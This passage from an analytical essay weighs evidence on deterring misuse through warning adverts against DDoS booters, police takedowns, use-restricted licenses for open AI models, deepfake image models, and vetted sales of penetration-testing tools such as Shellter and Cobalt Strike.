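UK attacks stopped growing while US attacks grew faster than before. The UK's change in slope relative to the US was −3.3 − 1.5 = −4.8. This assumes that, without the adverts, the UK slope would have risen by 1.5, as the US slope did. If it would instead have risen by the same proportion as the US slope, 28%, to about 4.1, the shortfall would be 4.2, so the choice of assumption makes little difference.

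It's harder to be sure that the adverts were responsible. A UK court sentenced a teenager over a large booter called vDOS on December 19, 2017, just before the campaign started, and attacks on UK targets fell by about 20% for three weeks. The National Crime Agency was also visiting potential offenders at home during the period, as Moneva and Leukfeldt point out. The adverts may have worked only in combination with the visits, or the visits may have caused most of the effect. The data also record where the victims were, so they reflect the behavior of UK customers only to the extent that those customers attacked UK targets.

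Collier and colleagues call the reduction "lasting", but UK attacks spiked in August 2018 and then began to grow again. I think the adverts, or something else that happened in those months, delayed growth by seven or eight months.

The researchers doubt that the adverts worked by frightening customers. They argue that people in the booter community told one another the attacks were harmless and effectively legal, and that the adverts made newcomers less likely to believe this. If so, the campaign mainly taught people that the attacks were illegal, which they had not known.

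Dutch police later coordinated similar campaigns in six countries. Some of the adverts stated the law, while others appealed to gamers' feelings about their friends ("DDoS ruins it for everyone"). The adverts linked to a police page with jokes, legal information and suggestions for a career in cybersecurity. Norway's campaign ended early because Google suspended the account for allegedly breaking its advertising rules.

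Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven of these campaigns from 2021 and 2022, comparing each country with European neighbors that had no adverts. Attacks fell by 36.1% in Portugal and rose by 29.6% during one of the two Dutch campaigns. The other five results were not statistically significant and ranged from a fall of 26.9% in Denmark to a rise of 14.1% in Finland.

Seven tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive, even if no campaign has any effect. I would not put much weight on the Portuguese result, or conclude that adverts increased attacks in the Netherlands. The study can't show that the adverts were useless either, because attack numbers vary so much. By my rough calculation, the Danish result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a half to a rise of about a tenth.

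### Closing the shop as well

Police have also targeted the booters themselves. The largest operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters. Visitors to those addresses saw a page about the takedown and the law. The National Crime Agency set up fake booters, which let customers register and then warned them about the legal consequences. Police also bought more search adverts, posted in hacking forums and visited some customers in person.

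*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% after the first wave of seizures and recovered within about six weeks. Some of the fall may have been seasonal, since two of the four datasets also show a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had no clear effect on the number of attacks.

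Of the 48 booters that the FBI closed in December, 25 came back at new web addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 that it closed in May came back. The new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered, so customers presumably found other booters or other methods. About a quarter of the IP addresses that visited a seized site also visited at least one other, which suggests that many customers already knew where else to go.

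The fake booters drew about 7,000 visits over two months, and interest faded after about a week. Their main purpose may have been to make customers distrust the real ones. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, describes the worry that the next booter might belong to the police as a powerful deterrent. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on a large hacking forum than researchers had seen five years earlier, and far less talk of booting as legal. But these changes in attitude did not keep the number of attacks down.

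The effects of earlier disruptions had also worn off. Collier and colleagues estimated that attacks fell by about 30% for 13 weeks after a popular forum closed its booter section in 2016, and by about 32% for 10 weeks after the FBI seized 15 web addresses in December 2018. They found no consistent effect from publicity about court cases, so making booters hard to find seems to have reduced attacks more than publicizing prison sentences for running them.

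### Why results differ so much

Warnings cut entry to a fake website by about a third but did not make intruders leave decoy computers. The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can explain why the results differ. Nobody has varied the likely causes one at a time, so the explanation that follows is inference.

Timing is one possible explanation. The Australian men saw the warning before they had done anything wrong, and they could obey it by closing a page. The intruders saw theirs after breaking in, when they had already put in the work and leaving would not undo the crime. The search adverts reached people earliest, when some were only finding out what a booter was.

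How committed people already are to the misuse probably matters at least as much. Results were most favorable among men who clicked on an advertisement out of curiosity and, if Collier's interpretation is right, among people who had not yet bought an attack. They were least favorable among intruders who had tried well over a hundred passwords and Pornhub users who had already ignored several warnings. This fits the earlier division between unknowing, tempted and committed misusers, although none of the researchers sorted people that way in advance.

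The effect of the perceived risk of detection is harder to assess. The administrator experiment suggests that visible signs of a guard work better than a statement about surveillance, and some reThink callers clearly believed that someone had seen them. But therapeutic messages also kept many men off the fake site. A reason to stop and think may be enough for people who are wavering, though those who have made up their minds may need evidence that someone will catch them.

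A man who leaves one pornography site can open another in seconds, so he gives up very little by obeying the warning. That may be part of why so many obeyed it, and it also makes it likely that some of the behavior moved to other sites. Only the booter studies measured attacks across the whole market, and the clearest reductions they found lasted weeks or months.

None of these experiments tested a warning inside a hacking tool or an AI model. The closest parallel to reThink is a hosted model whose provider detects a forbidden request, refuses it and explains why. From these results, I expect such a message to turn away some curious or ill-informed users, become less effective as the same people see it repeatedly, and do little to stop someone determined to get an answer. Offering a lawful alternative, such as a practice server that users may attack freely, would probably help.

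Sqlmap shows its notice only after the user has installed the program, chosen a target and typed the command. The results of the booter adverts suggest stating the rule where beginners first look for such a tool, in search results or on the download page. Developers of open-weight models can do this too, since they usually control the page where people first download the model.

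## Attaching use restrictions to open AI models

A developer who releases an open-weight model can use the license to make obeying a rule a condition of using the model, instead of only posting it on the download page. Responsible AI licenses do this, and they also try to bind people who never deal with the developer, such as someone who gets a modified copy from a third party.

### How a responsible AI license works

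CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) was the image generator Stable Diffusion's first license. It begins by permitting anyone, including businesses, to copy, modify and share the model worldwide, free of charge.

An attachment lists eleven forbidden uses, including breaking any law, exploiting minors, giving medical advice and using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". The list doesn't mention malware or computer intrusion, so a developer who borrowed it for a code-writing model would have to rely on the ban on breaking the law to forbid those uses.

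The license also requires anyone who distributes the model to pass on the restrictions. Suppose an architecture studio adapts Stable Diffusion to draw buildings and publishes its version, and a web company then offers that version to paying customers. The studio has to give the web company a copy of the license and write the forbidden uses into its own terms "as an enforceable provision". The web company has to do the same for its customers, because the license treats offering a model over the internet as distributing it. The restrictions also apply to a new model trained to imitate the old one, because the license counts the imitation as a derivative.

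BigScience, the research project that released BLOOM, lets people redistribute a model under any license that includes the use restrictions. A new license label on an adapted model therefore doesn't always mean that someone dropped the restrictions, which matters for interpreting the studies of labels below.

*Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the license's wording, argues that people who share the model must pass on the restrictions in enforceable form but don't have to enforce them, and that it is unclear who could. The studio may therefore have met its obligation just by pasting the list into its terms.

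The original developer doesn't have much power to enforce the restrictions either. The license reserves a right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", but that right has little practical effect once someone has downloaded the model. The license also has no clause that expressly ends a user's permission if they break the restrictions.

### Llama's terms and permissive licenses

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users of the language model to follow a separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. The policy forbids creating malware, using the model for military purposes or espionage, and getting around its safety measures. Unlike Stable Diffusion's list of restrictions, it directly addresses dual-use security work.

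Llama's terms also protect Meta's business. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licenses limit use in products with more than 700 million monthly users and restrict using Llama to train other models (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024, *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*).

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) requires anyone who shares the model to include a copy of the agreement. The agreement links to the acceptable-use policy, so recipients have to open a second document to find out which uses Meta forbids. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a page from a service that monitors changes to contracts, quotes a clause that lets Meta terminate the license of anyone who breaches it. That person must then delete the model.

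A permissive license such as MIT lets people copy, modify or sell the work as long as they keep the license text and copyright notice. The Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source does not allow licenses to restrict fields of use, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out. By that definition, neither Llama nor a model under a RAIL is open source.

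| | CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Llama licenses | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use and adapt | Anyone, free of charge | Free of charge, with limits for very large companies | Anyone, free of charge |
| Forbidden uses | Eleven, listed in the license | A separate acceptable-use policy | None |
| What people must pass on | The license and its use restrictions | The agreement and a notice naming Meta | The license text and copyright notice |
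| Express right to terminate for forbidden use | No | Yes | Not applicable |

### How many models carry restrictions

Researchers proposed licenses of this kind in 2018, but they were rare until BLOOM and Stable Diffusion were released under them in 2022. McDuff and colleagues counted RAIL licenses on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They found 209 model repositories with such a license in September 2022 (1% of those with any license), 4,035 (10%) in January 2023 and 41,700 (24%) in January 2024. Open Future's *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023) reports a smaller rise for the OpenRAIL family between September 2022 and January 2023, from 0.5% to 7%, and concludes that the licenses' impact had so far been limited.

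The number of restricted models has kept growing, but their share has fallen. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. RAIL licenses covered 12.1% of the licensed models, and open-source licenses without use restrictions covered 61.5%. That is roughly 79,000 restricted models, nearly twice as many as in January 2024, but their share was half what it had been then.

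The two surveys may have defined the category differently. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a broader group of AI-specific licenses, including Llama's, and found them on 19% of licensed models in April 2025. Adding Llama 2 to the January 2024 count gives 26%, so the share seems to have fallen under the broader definition too.

Some prominent developers have dropped use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with them, then released its R1 model under the MIT license, which has none. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 61.4% of the 500 models it covers had permissive licenses by August 2026. Someone who dislikes the terms of one open model can therefore often switch to another, an easy form of displacement.

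Counts of license labels also exaggerate how many people made a decision about restrictions. In January 2024, image generators were the most common type of model with a use-restricted license, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion adopting such a license. When thousands of people adapt a model and keep its license, their labels all reflect a single decision. Restricted models were also less prominent by downloads than by number, ranking behind models under Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

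Developers who write their own terms do not always think of cyberattacks. The 2025 study by McDuff and colleagues includes 308 licenses that people created with an online generator. The generator added a ban on weaponry and warfare to every license, but malware was an optional clause, and only 19% of the licenses included it. (Many of these licenses were for things such as medical or driving software, where malware may have seemed irrelevant.)

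None of these numbers is evidence that any user abandoned a plan that a license prohibited. If people read model licenses as rarely as they read other software licenses, most downloaders have never seen the list of prohibited uses.

### What happens to the terms downstream

People who publish an adapted model usually keep the original model's license. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 320,065 pairs of a Hugging Face model and an adapted version of it. The license changed in 15% of the pairs.

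When the license did change, it tended to become looser. The licenses for Gemma (Google's family of open models), Llama and Stable Diffusion were replaced more often than they replaced others, while the opposite was true of Apache and various Creative Commons licenses. Gemma's terms require people who share the model to give recipients a copy of the agreement, yet when its license changed, it most often became Apache or MIT.

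The 15% covers licenses of every kind, so we can't tell from it how many of the restricted models lost their restrictions. The same problem affects the figures from Stalnaker and colleagues, who found that the licenses differed in 24% of 274,104 pairs of original and adapted models. In 29% of the pairs that differed, the original had a declared license but the adapted model did not. Counting only changes from one declared license to another lowers the overall figure to 13%, close to Laufer's.

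Some uploaders do take care with licenses. Stalnaker and colleagues describe one who compressed a model whose creator had labeled its license only as "other". The uploader noticed that the model was based on Llama 2, added Meta's license files and told users that the licensing was uncertain.

Use restrictions mostly disappear when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues tracked license labels from models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They classed 35.5% of 362,424 model-to-application links as license violations. In 85% of those violations, the model had an AI-specific license and the application had a permissive one.

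A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Its sample was smaller and limited to models whose publishers had named their training data. StarCoder, a code-writing model, carries use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known license dropped its license label.

The same research group also audited permissive licenses, which don't restrict use. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether people had included the license text and copyright notices that the MIT, Apache and BSD licenses require. The full license text was missing from 95.8% of the 4,077 models and 96.5% of the 1,015 datasets labeled with one of these licenses.

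| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it | Does it concern use restrictions? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific label still there, dataset to model (*Don't Trust the Label*) | 55.8% | Yes |
| AI-specific label still there, model to application (*From Hugging Face to GitHub*) | 0.4% | Yes |
| AI-specific label still there, model to application (*Don't Trust the Label*) | 4.2% | Yes |
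| Permissive label still there, dataset to application (*Don't Trust the Label*) | 95.1% | No |
| Full license text with a permissively labeled model (*Permissive-Washing*) | 4.2% | No |
| Model's copyright notice still there in the application (*Permissive-Washing*) | 5.75% | No |

Inattention is enough to explain most of the contrast between 95.1% and the figures for AI-specific licenses, even if developers aren't deliberately removing restrictions they dislike. About 91% of the licenses in the GitHub projects were permissive. A programmer who puts the MIT license on every project without looking at the original licenses would preserve every permissive label and lose every other kind.

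The audit of permissive licenses supports this explanation. Keeping a copyright notice takes almost no effort and doesn't limit what anyone can do, but most applications leave it out. Even among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations, only seven had both the license text and a copyright notice.

The design of the sites may partly explain why models often lack the full text of their licenses. Developers on GitHub usually add a license file, and 91.9% of the permissively labeled applications included the full text of a license. Publishers on Hugging Face usually just label the license in the model's description, without adding a file. A developer who wants later users to see a list of forbidden uses should at least put the full license text next to the model.

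The 35.5% violation rate also depends on how the researchers interpreted the licenses. They wrote rules for AI-specific terms. A compatibility table from the European Commission's licensing tool, which has no such rules, flagged only 3.2% of the same type of link. Neither figure is based on court rulings.

The tracking methods could also miss restrictions that a company puts in its website's terms of service. The researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a named model, and many such programs probably download the model from its original page instead of containing a copy. Their users would then get the model from a page that states the license, although most would have no reason to visit that page.

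Losing a label affects whether later users can learn the rules, but it isn't itself misuse. A recipe website that drops StarCoder's terms may do no harm, while someone who uses a model to harass people may keep every notice in place.

### Deepfakes from restricted models

The best evidence here on what people do with restricted models comes from image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) looked for downloadable models that people had adapted to produce realistic pictures of a particular person. It found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022.

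Many of these models were probably for sexual images, though not all were. Uploaders had tagged 4,998 of them "sexy". Some of the people depicted were not celebrities in the usual sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

The researchers then examined 15,349 adapted versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer image generator from the company Black Forest Labs. They judged from names and descriptions whether each was meant to depict a real person:

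| Base model | Deepfake models on Hugging Face | Deepfake models on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. The researchers found no mention of the subjects' consent in the model descriptions they examined.

Hawkins and colleagues compared the models with the hosting sites' rules, not with the licenses of the original image generators. One of those licenses, CreativeML Open RAIL-M, has no clause on deepfakes or intimate images. Its bans on harassment and on breaking the law would cover many sexual images of real people, but probably not a picture of an actor in a spacesuit.

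Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* forbids uses that violate privacy law or other people's rights, but it has no express clause on intimate images. It ends automatically when a user breaches it. The model's download page, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*, explicitly lists "non-consensual nudity" among harmful uses, along with harassment and child exploitation.

Black Forest Labs also has a stricter *Usage Policy*, which is undated and may have been published later. It forbids realistic sexual depictions of real people without their "verified, documented, and informed consent", and it also covers adapted models. Any of these terms would probably have forbidden a model made to produce sexual images of a real person without consent, but many of the other celebrity models may have been allowed.

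Nobody knows how the 34,439 divide between the two. In the closer examination, 257 models counted as both deepfake and sexual, usually because they depicted someone who works in adult films. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that other uploaders hid a sexual purpose to stay within the sites' rules.

A developer can avoid some of this ambiguity. The license generator that McDuff and colleagues studied automatically includes a ban on altering a person's appearance or voice without informed consent. This clause would make it much easier to decide whether a celebrity model breaks the license, but preventing the breach would be just as hard.

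People made thousands of deepfake models despite the restrictions. They might have made even more without the restrictions, but the study can't show this because it has no comparable image generator with a permissive license. The higher share for Flux doesn't show the license's effect either. Flux came out later and produced better images, and either difference could have attracted people who wanted deepfakes, whatever its license allowed.

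Deepfake models made up 11% of the models on Civitai and 0.3% of those on Hugging Face. The license can't account for a gap that large, because someone adapting Stable Diffusion faced the same kind of base license on both sites.

The sites' own rules might explain the gap between them. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive depictions of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them. However, the sites also attract different users, and the researchers selected models from them in different ways, so the rules may explain only part of the gap.

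Civitai did seem to enforce its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors well. The researchers found no models designed to produce them, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material.

Removing a few accounts could also have greatly reduced the supply of celebrity models. One of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such models was responsible for 975 of them. The owner of a base model could complain about that user, but only the hosting site could close the account.

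### What the restrictions might still achieve

Supporters of use restrictions can argue that a license sets a norm, guides companies that want to comply and gives hosting sites a reason to remove a model, even if it would not stop a determined harasser.

Developers and some officials seem to agree on what the rules for using open models should be. Many licenses have similar bans on harassment, deception and discrimination, and the engineering association IEEE has published a standard for such clauses. A French government center for digital regulation prefers open models whose licenses rule out unethical uses. However, this agreement doesn't show that users follow the rules.

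Responsible AI licenses could increase misuse if they persuade worried developers to release models they would otherwise have kept private. In interviews, four people who had released projects under these licenses described a tension between wanting to share their work and worrying about how it would be used. McDuff and colleagues present the licenses as an alternative to releasing a model without restrictions or not releasing it at all. If a developer would otherwise have released the model under the MIT license, adding restrictions can only reduce misuse or have no effect.

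The argument that use restrictions deter companies is plausible but untested. A company with lawyers and a reputation has more to lose than an anonymous uploader, and it may choose a different model if the license forbids its planned use. The studies of lost labels neither refute nor support this, because they covered public code projects, where many developers have no legal department, and did not examine how any company used a model.

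Better tools could help companies that want to comply. Jewitt and colleagues built a program that compares the licenses of a model and an application and suggests a compatible one. It found a solution for 86.4% of the model-to-application violations they had identified, so developers could resolve most of these conflicts without giving up the model. In *Current Model Licensing Practices Are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) blame a lack of standards for much of the noncompliance and have drafted a new set of model licenses.

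The argument about hosting sites is weaker than it first appears, because a site can apply its own rules to every model, including those with permissive licenses, without relying on the base license. Hugging Face already had a rule that probably covered the nearly 200 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found there, but the models were still available. A use restriction might help the original developer persuade a reluctant site to act, but somebody would first have to find the model and complain.

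McDuff and colleagues (2025) call the tools for this kind of monitoring "severely lacking". Programs that scan code can find where someone is using a restricted model, but usually not what they are using it for. The researchers suggest a public channel for reporting violations, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks that identify its output.

Watermarks, fingerprints and public complaints would each solve only part of the problem. A watermark might show that a harassing image came from Stable Diffusion, but not who made it. A fingerprint can't help if the user never shares the adapted model. Public complaints work best when the misuse is visible, so they are more useful against deepfake models on a public website than against a hacker who runs a code-writing model at home.

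The researchers also note that developers have been uncertain about adding use restrictions, partly because no court has tested them. Because developers have no practical way to detect violations, the researchers expect that some may try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks. This change would be in every copy of the model, even those shared without the license, though a later user might be able to train the ability back in.

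## Controlling who gets a penetration-testing tool

Developers may be able to control who gets a tool even if they can't control what people do with it once they've downloaded it. Some makers of penetration-testing software sell only to vetted buyers and others publish their tools for anyone to use, but criminals use both kinds.

Penetration testers break into an organization's computers with its permission and then report how they did it. A bank might hire them to find out whether an intruder who had taken over one employee's laptop could reach the payment system, and whether the bank's security staff would notice. The test is useful only if the testers behave like real intruders, so they need software that can do what an intruder's software does, including avoid detection. The software can't check whether its users have permission. In an article about one such tool, Tom's Hardware saw only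 one difference between the tool's intended use and cybercrime, which is that professionals "have to ask for permission first".

Many penetration-testing tools have one part that runs on the computer under attack and another that sends it instructions from a command-and-control server, or control server. Outsiders can often find these servers on the internet, so researchers usually estimate misuse by counting them.

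### Open downloads and vetted sales

Anyone can download Metasploit, a free testing tool, and its BSD license does not restrict use. Sliver, another testing tool, is also open source. Developers who publish this way can add an "authorized use only" notice like sqlmap's, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the program.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that lets testers imitate what an intruder does after getting into a network. Its owner, the security company Fortra, vets buyers and requires them to comply with usage restrictions and export controls, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*. Shellter helps testers get their other tools past antivirus software. Its maker limits the countries it sells to, investigates organizations that want to buy it and requires them to accept a license agreement.

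Vetting excludes some honest people. A student, a two-person security firm or a tester in the wrong country may fail the checks or be unable to afford the product. But the vendor knows who its customers are and can refuse to supply them again, which Metasploit's developers can't do.

### A vetted customer's copy gets out

The Shellter Project released version 11.0 of Shellter Elite, its most advanced product, on April 16, 2025. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER*, criminals were using it by the end of that month to hide infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other personal data. One malicious file Elastic examined had a start date of April 27, eleven days after the release. By May 16, somebody was advertising Shellter Elite on a crime forum.

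The five files that Elastic listed all had the same license expiry time, to a fraction of a second. Elastic suspected that Shellter gives each license its own expiry time and that all the files therefore came from one copy. Shellter's vendor then confirmed that a company had leaked its copy soon after buying licenses.

The Hacker News (2025) quotes a statement from the vendor, Shellter, that its "rigorous vetting process" had prevented such incidents since it launched an earlier product in February 2023. If so, vetting worked for 26 months. But Shellter could only count the incidents it had heard about. SecurityWeek's *Legitimate Shellter Pen-Testing Tool Used in Malware Attacks* reports that Shellter identified the customer in this case only after Elastic had published its findings and supplied samples.

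Shellter then accused Elastic of knowing about the problem for several months without reporting it, but Elastic's report, published on July 3, dates the discovery to mid-June. Either way, the delay in telling Shellter could have made the leak worse, because the customer might have received a newer version that was even better at avoiding detection. Shellter said it was "sheer luck" that this had not happened. A vendor that relies on vetting also needs to make it easy for antivirus companies to report a leak, and to persuade them to do so.

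It isn't clear what the customer did wrong. The vendor says the customer "leaked" its copy, while SecurityWeek also describes the copy as stolen. Better background checks might have exposed a buyer who was working for criminals, but they would not have prevented a theft from an honest buyer. To reduce the risk of theft, a vendor would also have to check how customers store the software.

Even good vetting becomes less reliable as the number of customers grows, because each customer could leak the tool and one leak can supply any number of criminals. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the vendor cut each customer's risk to 0.1%, the chance would still be about 10%. These figures are illustrative, since Shellter has not published its number of customers.

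Attackers used the leaked copy of Shellter to deliver at least three families of infostealer. The copy was especially valuable because the vendor had limited who could get it. Elastic notes that antivirus products recognize Shellter's free version more easily, partly because defenders understand it better. Restricting a tool can therefore preserve its value for anyone who steals it as well as for paying testers.

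Still, the licensing system was useful after the leak. The files had the same expiry time, which helped Elastic trace them to what looked like a single copy, and the vendor could cut off the customer and change the next version. Elastic also found that many functions in the criminals' files would stop working after April 17, 2026, when the license expired. An expiry date like this limits the damage even if nobody finds the thief, at least until someone removes the expiry check.

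The case supports vetting as a way to delay misuse. Criminals apparently went two years without the earlier product but got the new one, Shellter Elite, in less than two weeks. If it had been free, they could have had it on the day it was released.

### Going after cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike's owner faced the same problem on a larger scale. Criminals had removed the license checks from older versions of the program, which dates from 2012. Vetting new buyers could not stop people from using these cracked copies, because those people had never applied to buy the product.

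Attackers used cracked copies against the government of Costa Rica and Ireland's health service. Microsoft linked more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in more than 19 countries to ransomware associated with such copies. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Groups working for the governments of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies.

Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which healthcare providers share information about security threats, asked a federal court in New York for permission to disrupt the servers behind the attacks, and the court granted it on March 31, 2023. The order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, which would help take the servers offline. It also let them seize domain names that criminals used to store and share malicious versions of the program, according to Axios' *Microsoft and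 cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023).

The plaintiffs could sue without knowing who the criminals were. According to SecurityWeek, the lawsuit named 16 "John Does", and the complaint said they included members of the Conti, BlackCat and LockBit ransomware groups and people who sell access to hacked networks. Suing unknown people abroad is unlikely to produce damages, but it can give a court a reason to order measures against the servers they use.

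Fortra's license probably did not help much in the case, because people who used cracked copies had never agreed to it. Copyright law can apply to anyone who copies or alters a program without permission, even if they have never seen the license. Microsoft says the action included copyright claims over its own code and Fortra's. Its announcement does not list the other claims or explain which ones persuaded the court, so the court may not have relied on copyright alone.

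The copyright claims nevertheless show an advantage of selling a tool instead of giving it away. Metasploit's license allows anyone to copy and modify the program, so a criminal doesn't infringe copyright merely by downloading it. Its developers would need another legal basis for an order like Fortra's.

In July 2024, after a three-year investigation, Britain's National Crime Agency led an international police operation called Operation Morpheus. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) went offline. This rate suggests that most hosting companies will act when police point out a criminal server. It doesn't measure how many servers the police missed or how quickly criminals set up new ones.

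Fortra and its partners continued sending takedown notices and automated part of the process. They have also seized more than 200 domains. Fortra says the average time between detecting an unauthorized copy and its takedown is now under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

Other vendors may find this hard to copy. Commentators in a SANS newsletter for security professionals credited Microsoft's size and reputation, and one asked whether every software company could or should be expected to do the same. A two-person company with a popular testing tool would struggle to pay for a similar lawsuit, let alone years of takedown notices.

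### Did unauthorized use fall by 80%?

Shortly before the order's second anniversary, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% over two years. It did not explain how it counted them. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports the figure and includes comments from Fortra and Microsoft, but gives no independent count.

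Spamhaus, an organization that tracks malicious internet activity, publishes its own counts of criminals' control servers. The latest figures come from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026), and the rest of the series goes back to 2023:

| Half-year | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | All control servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 15,226 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 14,248 |
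| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 13,720 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 17,258 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 21,425 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 14,952 |

These figures are inconsistent with an 80% fall in Cobalt Strike servers by early 2025. An 80% fall to the 3,737 servers counted in late 2024 would require a starting count of about 18,700, but Spamhaus found only 16,796 control servers of all kinds in the first half of 2023. Between late 2023 and late 2024, the Cobalt Strike count fell by 34%.

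Fortra could still be right, because a copy of the program is not the same as a server. The two organizations may also count over different periods. Suppose criminals start 100 servers a week and each one runs for five weeks. About 500 servers will be running at any moment. If faster takedowns cut that to one week, only about 100 will be running, a fall of 80%, even though criminals start as many as before. A daily count would show this fall, but a count of every server seen in six months would show little of it.

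Even in that case, faster takedowns would help victims, because an attacker who loses a control server can lose contact with infected computers and has to spend time setting up another. But Fortra would have shortened the time servers stayed online without necessarily reducing the number of people using its software illegally.

The timing of the changes doesn't suggest that any one operation caused them. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Q3–2023* (2023) found that the Cobalt Strike count barely changed in the summer after the court order. The first large fall in the table, 41%, came in early 2024, before the police operation. After that operation the count rose in two consecutive half-years. The steepest fall came in 2026, a year after Fortra announced its success. Takedowns continued throughout, so they may have had a delayed effect, but other causes could also explain the pattern.

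Recorded Future, which tracks hackers' servers, reported in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) that Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the control servers linked to security-testing tools, down from about two-thirds in 2024. It attributes the lower share partly to a slight decline in Cobalt Strike detections and partly to its own decision to track more tools. Cobalt Strike was therefore still very common after the supposed 80% fall. This doesn't directly contradict Fortra, since a large fall could have happened before 2024, and Recorded Future's count may include some lawful tests.

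Fortra could resolve much of this by publishing monthly counts and explaining what it counts as a copy. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that takedowns made cracked copies less convenient to use, but not that misuse fell by four-fifths.

### Fewer attacks, or the same attacks with Sliver?

In the 2026 figures, Cobalt Strike fell by 68% in six months, while Sliver rose by 58% and took first place. Spamhaus says the change may reflect successful disruption, a shift in attackers' tactics, or both.

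A simple comparison suggests that some attackers switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver, while others stopped or moved to a different kind of program. Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers while Sliver gained 1,104, about half as many. The total for all the testing tools in Spamhaus's top 20 fell 22%, from 5,870 servers to 4,577.

However, the total number of control servers fell by 30%, so there was also a broader decline. If Cobalt Strike and Sliver had both followed the overall trend, Cobalt Strike would have ended with about 2,408 servers and Sliver with about 1,329. Cobalt Strike ended about 1,300 below its trend level, while Sliver ended about 1,680 above its own, more than offsetting Cobalt Strike's shortfall.

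Neither calculation tracks individual attackers, so it is possible that none of them switched tools. Criminals who used Cobalt Strike might have quit while a different group took up Sliver. Server counts also don't measure the number of victims, because an attacker may run a dozen servers or use a single one to break into a dozen companies.

The drop in Cobalt Strike servers may also reflect changes at Chinese hosting companies. The number of control servers located in China fell by 1,962 in the first half of 2026, and Spamhaus praised large declines on the networks of Alibaba and Tencent. Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) lists Cobalt Strike among the tools closely linked to groups associated with China. If many of the missing Cobalt Strike servers had been on Chinese networks, the hosting companies may have removed them, or Spamhaus may have become less able to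 detect them. Spamhaus doesn't break down its Cobalt Strike count by country, so this is only a possibility.

The organizations that track these tools also disagree about Sliver. Bridewell saw Sliver servers increase notably in 2024 as Cobalt Strike declined, and Recorded Future (2025) also reported that Sliver was rising significantly, but Spamhaus's figures show Sliver falling in both halves of 2024. In 2025, Spamhaus saw Sliver grow rapidly, while Recorded Future saw it lose fifth place among testing tools. A claim about displacement based on only one of these organizations could easily be wrong.

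Records of break-ins would be more informative. Companies that investigate attacks often learn which tools the intruder used. If they pooled their records, they could check whether attacks using Cobalt Strike had stopped or whether similar attacks now used Sliver. They would need to compare data from the same investigators and similar kinds of victim each year, because a change in who hired the investigators could look like a change in crime.

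Researchers could also follow known criminal groups over time. If a group lost its Cobalt Strike servers and returned with Sliver a week later, that would be a clear case of displacement. A three-month delay before returning, or fewer companies attacked afterward, would be evidence of a real reduction even if the group eventually switched tools.

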